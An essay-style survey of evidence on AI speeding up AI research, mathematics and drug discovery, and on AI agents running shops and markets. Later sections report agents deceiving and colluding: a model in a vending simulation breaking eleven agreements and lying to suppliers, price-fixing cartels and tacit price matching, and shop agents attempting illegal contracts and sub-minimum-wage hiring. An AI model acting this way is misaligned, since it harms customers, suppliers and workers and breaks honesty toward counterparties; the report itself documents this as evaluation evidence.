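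Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The quantity of code is still a better measure of speed than Claude's share of Anthropic's codebase, which was over 90 per cent in September, because a company could reach that share by producing the same amount of code as before with less typing.

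Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what the eightfold figure would imply. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half reading, thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues, and that AI helps only with the coding. A standard economic model then gives

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^β

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With β at 0.5, eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

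Research also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, in which the overall speed of research is researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55, times computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive gives about 1.8 times the overall speed. Doubling the overall speed would take researchers who are 3.5 times as productive.

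The true figure could be lower, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In a 2025 METR experiment, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Kwa adjusts for this with a middle value of 1.83, and assumes AI helps least with the most important code. Under these assumptions, researchers become about 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive, and Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.4 to 1.5.

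| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher's output | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI code is wordier and helps least where the stakes are highest | 4.4 times | 1.8–2.1 times | 1.4–1.5 times |

Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa mentions colleagues who have AI build a diagram of everything a project depends on, which nobody would have made by hand. But he leaves out any help AI gives with thinking and planning, and a modest gain there would raise the estimates. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Those experiments still have to wait for chips, and many will produce nothing useful.

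People's own sense of how much AI speeds them up is a less reliable guide than the code they produce. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that their best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers were new to the tools, but feeling faster does not necessarily mean producing more valuable work. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

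Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate rather than speeding up (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

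A steady index does not show how fast progress would have been without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might have kept the laboratory's pace level when it would otherwise have slowed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, was more positive in an interview released on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His claim could be consistent with the steady index if the company now releases models more often but each brings a smaller improvement, or if the change came after October. A new reading of the index would be more informative than either explanation.

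### What agents can do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

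How much time this saves depends on how long people spend giving instructions and checking results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it takes half an hour whether or not the agent succeeds. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At the March success rate, the researcher spends 2.8 hours on an average task, a saving of 6 per cent. At the October rate, the average is 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 per cent. Doubling the success rate increased the saving nearly fivefold, because in March the time lost on failed attempts cancelled most of the time saved on successful ones. Agents that succeed only about half the time can still be useful, and a further improvement could matter more than the last one did.

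The 46 per cent covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. It excludes the tasks they kept because an agent would obviously fail, and the months people spend deciding what to investigate. If researchers now delegate harder tasks than they did in March, the percentages understate how much the agents have improved.

OpenAI had announced in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use. One of those measures is spending, which reflects researchers' demand for the agents but doesn't measure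 how much better the next model will be. The highest bills for coding agents reached 23,000 dollars a day by November, according to Udinmwen.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments, which none of the companies' figures capture. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in coding skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

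This result matters for the computing bottleneck because a researcher who needs less than half the chip-hours to reach the same conclusion can do more research with a fixed supply of chips. It also weakens the common view that AI can only write code for researchers. But the model did not choose the eight questions, and choosing a question that deserves a year of a laboratory's effort may be a rarer skill than answering it.

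### Three readings of the evidence

Ramez Naam wrote his sceptical essay in September, before METR published. In Smith's summary, he argues that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. OpenAI's November figures support the first claim, since the agents failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. But the success rate had doubled in seven months, so these failures are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

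Later evidence gives less support to his claim that nothing has accelerated. The claim was a fair reading of the public models, and Google DeepMind's steady index is consistent with it. But METR's main estimate contradicts it for Anthropic, and even the figure of 1.4 for all developers is an acceleration. Only the lowest estimate, 1.1, is close to what he described.

Naam also calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If by strength he means the returns to research, r, then r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than any of the published ranges. He may also be counting the slowdown from scarce chips, which r excludes. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

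Dwarkesh Patel points out that within three years AI models went from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving a Millennium Prize problem. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research suits them even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains better models, and it can measure that. During the main stage of training, for instance, it can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years at most, and he expects superintelligence by 2030.

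Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that someone must first define the measure in a way that an AI cannot cheat, and that turning vague aims into such measures is most of the work. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a real advance shows up on many unrelated measures at once, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also cites a study he helped to fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training since 2019 than better model designs. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without experts from other fields.

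That is a reasonable answer to the worry about cheating on a single measure, but OpenAI's numbers are harder for him to explain. Engineers can check inference code quite easily by comparing its output with the old version's and timing both, yet agents fail at this work three times out of four. So far, being easy to check is evidently not enough. Checking can also take a lot of computing power. A computer can verify many proofs with little of it, while testing a training method at full size may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. TasteVal is the best evidence for his view because it suggests that AI can learn which of these large tests to run.

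Cotra (2026) gives the boldest reading in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from a doubling in the speed of overall progress. Progress comes from better software and more training computation. Only the software part sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the estimate to about ten. In what she calls a naive extrapolation, AI that makes researchers ten times faster soon builds AI that makes them faster still, leading to superintelligence within a year.

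Her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold one from Anthropic's staff polls, though staff answered those polls by voting with emoji. Her figure is also very sensitive to the speed-up in overall progress that it starts from. If that speed-up was 1.4 instead of 2, the same method, before the correction for harder ideas, gives a speed-up of about three for researchers. Kwa's calculation from code output, which used data from the spring, also gave about three.

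The larger gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. METR compared one rate of progress before October 2025 with one rate after it. A steady pace at twice the old speed fits that comparison, while compounding would require a further rise. Cotra's reasoning explains why the pace might not rise further, since AI has to help more and more just to maintain it as ideas get harder to find. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This would be the most important finding for Cotra's extrapolation, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

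### What to watch in 2027

The best way to tell these views apart would be to measure how fast the capability index rises during 2027, including unreleased models and adjusting for any change in the growth of training computation. Naam's view implies that the index will rise at about the same pace as before October 2025, or slow back towards it. A steady rise at about twice that pace would suggest that AI has made research faster, but that harder ideas or scarce chips offset any further help from AI. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, the pace should pass four times the earlier one during the year and still be increasing.

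A year with no change in the index would be consistent with Patel's view, because he expects the big change only once AI matches the best researchers. It would count against his view if a company handed nearly all of its research to AI and the index still didn't change.

After a year of data, METR's interval still runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 would be indistinguishable from noise, though a rise to 4 should be visible. Evaluators will need harder tests before then, or a real acceleration could go undetected because scores are already near the maximum.

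In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance of above 50 per cent that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gives around 20 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and for 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

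## AI in charge of scientific research

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI system can in principle work on every part of it. Most other sciences also require work in the physical world, such as waiting for cells to grow, building instruments and seeing whether patients recover. An AI that could run OpenAI's research might therefore be bad at running a cancer institute.

### Four jobs in managing research

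A research director chooses problems, designs experiments, gets them carried out and judges the results.

People still make most of the choices about what to research. OpenAI's staff, for example, set the priorities for its automated research intern. In mathematics, these choices may now matter less. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that his colleagues used to study one problem at a time, but with AI they can work on thousands at once. A hospital that can fund only one clinical trial still has to choose which one to run.

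AI is further ahead at designing experiments. On the TasteVal tasks, which covered only AI research, it chose experiments more efficiently than recruited experts did. How well it carries them out depends on the field. In mathematics, the equivalent step is writing the proof, which an AI can do alone. In a biology laboratory, robots handle standard steps such as moving liquids between plates, and people do much of the rest.

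Research fields differ most in how they judge results. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Without such a check, AI can make reviewers' work harder. In a news report quoted on New Savanna (2026), journal editors complain about a flood of plausible papers and proofs, apparently written by AI, with errors that mathematicians struggle to spot.

### The case for AI direction

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task, much as economists ask how much an extra worker or acre raises output. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and physicists who are short of accelerator data might gain little from being smarter. He lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict,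 human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, but never the laws of physics.

He still thinks the returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that they depend more on ingenuity than on money or laboratory time, because the same few people make them repeatedly, often in small projects that nobody thought promising. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. An AI that did a biologist's whole job, including directing the people and robots in the laboratory, might make such discoveries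 ten times as fast. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and some can't start until others have produced results.

His evidence comes only from discoveries that people made, so it leaves out small, unpromising projects that failed. A scientist who makes one big discovery also gets better students and equipment for the next one. The CRISPR delay is better evidence, but biologists spent part of those 25 years finding out what bacteria used CRISPR for, and an AI would have needed those experiments too.

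William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They apply the growth equation used in models of the software loop to technology instead of software, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year, which they treat as the normal pace. Making a century of progress in a decade requires ten times that pace.

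- Research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. The factor is more than ten because extra researchers partly repeat each other's work.
- Effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over ten years, that multiplies it by about 29.

Together these make about 620 times the present effort. The paper's conservative case assumes that AI has just matched the world's human researchers, training runs can't get bigger, and AI does not speed up its own development. Better software and more chips still multiply AI research effort by five every year, or about ten million times in a decade. That is equivalent to more than 300 years of progress under the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase to allow for experiments and equipment, but the increase in the conservative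 case is still about a thousand times larger.

This margin depends on the form of the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a logarithm instead in a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell. The reasoning is that a growing number of AI researchers would soon run out of tasks they could do in parallel and be left with experiments that have to happen in sequence. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this assumption.

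Their estimate is also an average across fields. They point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine stood still. Progress of that kind would do little for patients waiting for new cancer drugs.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics has produced the best evidence that AI can do research beyond the reach of people. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, eventually staying below n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for a fixed ε, some arrangements of points keep exceeding the bound however large n gets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified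 the proof. OpenAI published it with a companion paper by independent mathematicians, and the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman said he would accept it for any journal. After the model produced the proof, the human contribution was to check and explain it.

Human and AI contributions are harder to separate for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The open problem was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September and wrote the full proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hours earlier, as Lance Fortnow recounts on Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. They had Lean-verified proofs of three results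 and were holding back a fourth until its verification finished. Because people were publishing related results on the same day, nobody can say how much later the solution would have come without OpenAI's model.

The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one particular line. This sets the tightest possible limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number. On 20 November Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it came as Lean code and a four-page note, without a paper. The code runs to 17 million lines. According to Alpöge, he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together,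 and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

Nobody can read all 17 million lines of the proof, so people relied on four tests for AI-written proofs that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passed all four.

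1. The statement has to be right, because Lean would happily accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had examined carefully.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got identical copies of the raw proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports no errors in any of its 175,187 modules.
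3. The code has to prove that statement and no other. Someone could hide a changed definition or an extra axiom in so much code. The community wrote the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.
4. The checking program has to be sound. Lean's own has had a bug that put this in doubt, which its developers fixed within four hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026). People therefore ran the proof through several checkers written independently of one another. One of them took less than 28 minutes.

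Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped find the proof. This matters little, because the checking programs determine the result, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun them.

### Why proofs suit AI so well

An AI that finds one correct proof in every thousand attempts is very useful if a computer does the checking, but it would waste a human referee's time. Automatic checking lets a model try unlikely arguments and quickly discard the ones that fail. Theoretical computer science has the same advantage, because its results are theorems too. Checked results also accumulate. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how every definition and lemma added to Lean's library remains available to later researchers, which makes the next proof easier to write.

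No program can check in a similar way whether a molecule slows Alzheimer's disease. Researchers have to test it in cells, then animals, then people, and the results are noisy and may not carry over to the next stage. Testing a thousand bad ideas for drugs could use up a laboratory's budget, and any that reached human trials could hurt people. The record in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that AI can find ideas people missed, but much weaker evidence that it could direct a hospital's research.

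### The part that thinking cannot speed up

Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent thinking and seven spent on experiments, trials and waiting. Unlimited intelligence would remove the three years of thinking, but the drug would still take seven years, a speed-up of 1.43 times.

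| Speed of thinking | Thinking is 3 of 10 years | Thinking is 9 of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.5 years (1.18 times as fast) | 5.5 years (1.8 times) |
| 10 times | 7.3 years (1.37 times) | 1.9 years (5.3 times) |
| Unlimited | 7 years (1.43 times) | 1 year (10 times) |

In the middle column, the step from tenfold to unlimited thinking saves less than four months.

The best-known practical case is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Its co-creator Demis Hassabis, quoted by Blekhman in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compared this to doing a billion years of PhD work in one year. Drug development did not speed up on anything like that scale. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* explains the gap with a model that multiplies the productivities of four stages of research, so that the weakest stage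 limits the whole. The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from multiplication, because a hundredfold gain at one stage would raise the product a hundredfold, however slow the others were. The bottleneck appears when the times of the stages add up, as in Amdahl's law.

But Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, and a good research director changes the list. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, and better choices raise that to one in two. Each trial takes as long as before, but the same number of trials yields five times as many drugs.

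Better drugs also need smaller trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks each drug could take about a year.

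This is a good answer for drugs with large, quick effects, but it is less convincing for safety, since a group of 25 would almost certainly miss a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. Showing that a drug against ageing works might take decades unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei thinks such a sign may be the most important thing missing. Laboratories could also develop many more drugs at once, but each would take as long as before, and they would compete for patients and equipment.

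### AI-designed drugs and automated laboratories

Clinical results for AI-designed drugs are promising so far, but limited. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested rentosertib, a drug against a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's software had picked the protein to target and designed the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, the volume of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose, and fell by an average of 20 among the 17 on a placebo. This is encouraging because the disease usually gets steadily worse, but with groups this small, chance could account for much of the difference. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate molecule, while human testing had already lasted more than three years when the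 trial results came out.

AI-led drug selection has also had failures. In May 2025 the company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

Automated laboratories have made faster progress on narrower questions. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb and colleagues had a team of AI agents look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature, proposed experiments, analysed the data and picked out ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. People did the laboratory work, but robots did most of it in a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for the robots to test, and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40 per cent. The protein glows, so the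 robots could measure the yield of every mixture directly, but few questions in medicine can be answered by such a simple automated measurement.

### Whether solved problems are the goal

The case for AI direction assumes that science exists to solve problems. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, rejected this in a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that a famous problem is valuable because people usually have to invent new ideas to solve it, which others then simplify and teach until students can use them. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers would bypass this process. The Riemann proof released ten weeks later closely fitted their description. Two days after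 its release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that the checks had settled whether it was correct, but that nobody yet understood it.

Tao also worries about the supply of good open problems, which he compares to a non-renewable resource that people are mining (quoted in Willison, 2026). He writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, so researchers have a reason to keep promising directions secret.

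Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, refused to sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve, as he did from Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. But some mathematicians want understanding mainly in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies more confidently in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, he says, and some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for any one person to absorb. He argues that groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. In the other response, M. Levent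 Doğan shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for but thinks they criticise their own institutions too little. Universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, and AI is now extremely good at producing papers.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that using AI to produce more papers could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They think the growth in papers may be part of the cause, because scientists with limited time rely on already famous work and miss new ideas. If so, using AI to write more papers would be like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. They also expect more errors, having found mistakes in the use of machine learning in over 600 papers across 30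 fields. Accurate predictions can also prolong belief in a wrong theory. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions very well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits.

Some direct evidence supports their view. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by James Evans and co-authors in which scientists who used AI published more, were cited more and won promotion sooner. Their research also clustered around a smaller set of topical questions. These are correlations, and they might arise because ambitious scientists both adopt AI early and choose fashionable topics.

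A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it concerns the AI of July 2025, whereas company leaders are predicting what very different systems will do. This objection is stronger against the argument about errors, since better AI would make fewer of them and could find other people's, as the essay suggests. It is weaker against the argument about attention, because people could not keep up with a thousand papers a day even if all of them were excellent. AI could read them instead, but science might then advance without people understanding it.

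Whether that would be a loss depends partly on the field. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in weather forecasting or materials science a good result may matter more than an explanation. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and patients still benefited. But the people who oversee an AI research director need to understand the field to do their own job. If a funder rewards the director for solving problems, the director has an incentive to choose easy ones, pursuing a proxy instead of the intended goal. A board that no longer understood the field couldn't tell whether the solutions were worth having.

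## AI in charge of companies and industries

The owners of a company, unlike a funder that puts an AI in charge of research, can judge the AI by the profit it makes. Profit is a proxy too, and an AI can raise it by cheating, but researchers can measure it. Since 2025 they have let AI agents run shops, trade with one another, do freelance work and form teams of up to 80.

### Why an AI-run firm might do better

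Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for the automated firm in a January 2025 essay. He argues that people underestimate AI because they picture everyone having a very smart assistant. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he writes that the collective advantages of AIs come from being digital and have nothing to do with IQ. Because AIs are digital, a company can copy them, merge them, or distil them into smaller and cheaper versions.

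Suppose a chain of shops has forty regions and one outstanding regional manager. It can promote her, but it can't copy her, and training the other managers to her level would take years. The chain could put copies of an equally good AI manager to work in all forty regions the same day.

The copies could also share a memory. If one of them learns that a supplier always delivers late before a holiday, the other thirty-nine could know it at once, and the company would keep knowledge that it would lose when a human manager retired. Patel gives the example of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who sees his company mostly through summaries and meetings, while a central AI could take in every customer conversation and every engineering decision.

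A superintelligent AI could also attend to small transactions, for example by reading every invoice a company receives. A firm that receives 100,000 invoices a month would need about thirty full-time staff to spend three minutes on each, so most firms check a sample.

The economist Ronald Coase gave the standard account of how such savings would affect firms. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he asked why companies exist at all if markets work so well. A bakery could hire a new driver every morning, but finding one, agreeing a price and writing a contract all cost something, so it keeps one on staff. Managing employees also costs something, and the cost rises as the firm grows and its managers lose track of the work. Coase argued that a firm grows until handling one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying from outside.

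Patel infers that AI firms could become far larger than human ones, because AI lowers the cost of coordinating work inside a firm. But AI could also lower the cost of using markets. A bakery's AI agent might compare five hundred drivers every morning and sign a contract with the best one before the bread is baked. If the cost of using markets falls further than the cost of managing, firms will shrink.

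### AI shopkeepers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small test of whether AI can manage a business. For about a month in the spring of 2025, a Claude model ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop.

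The shop lost money. Claudius turned down an offer of 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it gave employees a discount even though they were almost all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Anthropic still thought it plausible that AI middle managers were coming soon, because better tools could fix many of these mistakes and an AI would only have to match human performance at a lower cost.

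The second phase partly supported this. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), newer models largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting either. Claudius also got software for tracking customers and a stock list that always showed what it had paid.

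Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline, but this helped much less. Although discounts fell by about 80 per cent, Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. This is a problem for Patel's forty copies, because copying a good manager also copies its weaknesses, which makes the copies poor supervisors of one another.

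People also had to stop the agents from making illegal deals. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, a kind of contract American law has banned since 1958, and Claudius tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. The staff of a newsroom did more damage to the agents running a kiosk there. Futurism reports that these agents started with 1,000 dollars, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

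Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, which lets it compare models. In *Vending-Bench 2*, as Epoch AI describes it, each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

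The models are still well below the 63,000 dollars that Andon Labs estimated for a human. In July 2026, three of them ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at 11,182 dollars, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 18 per cent of the human estimate, but the comparison is a little unfair because the estimate is for a machine without such rivals and no person has actually earned that amount.

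How Opus 5 won matters more than the amount. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. But Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). A month earlier, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* had reported similar conduct by another Claude model, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

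An AI doesn't have to be dishonest to succeed. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who had received a faulty item and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded none. But an owner who looked only at the balance would have no reason to prefer an honest AI when a dishonest one earned more.

### Markets made of agents

Microsoft researchers tested the other half of Coase's comparison, the cost of using markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for 100 customers among 300 businesses, which had agents of their own. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. The agent's score was

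customer's gain = value of the order, if it meets every requirement − price paid

The researchers set the value at twice the average price. If a meal costs 11 dollars on average, a customer who buys it for 9 dollars gains 13 dollars at the right restaurant but loses 9 dollars at one without live music.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the greatest possible total gain. With an ordinary keyword search, most models did worse, though the leading ones still did better than always buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the dish.

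When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer, which won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. This gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones, so a business in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what it sells.

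These models are now more than a year old, and some of the faults look easy to fix. For example, a marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and then show them together. Collusion is a harder problem. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. In economic theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Agents with a private channel had instead agreed minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

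Competition law generally punishes agreements between sellers, but it is much harder to apply to prices that converge without an agreement. So AI could improve the management of every firm in an industry and still leave customers paying more.

### Doing the whole job

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid work AI can do from start to finish. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the 240 projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork and include architecture, video, data analysis and product design. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

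When the index came out in the autumn of 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the success rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The top rate had risen sixfold in under a year, though the best agent still failed on about five projects in six.

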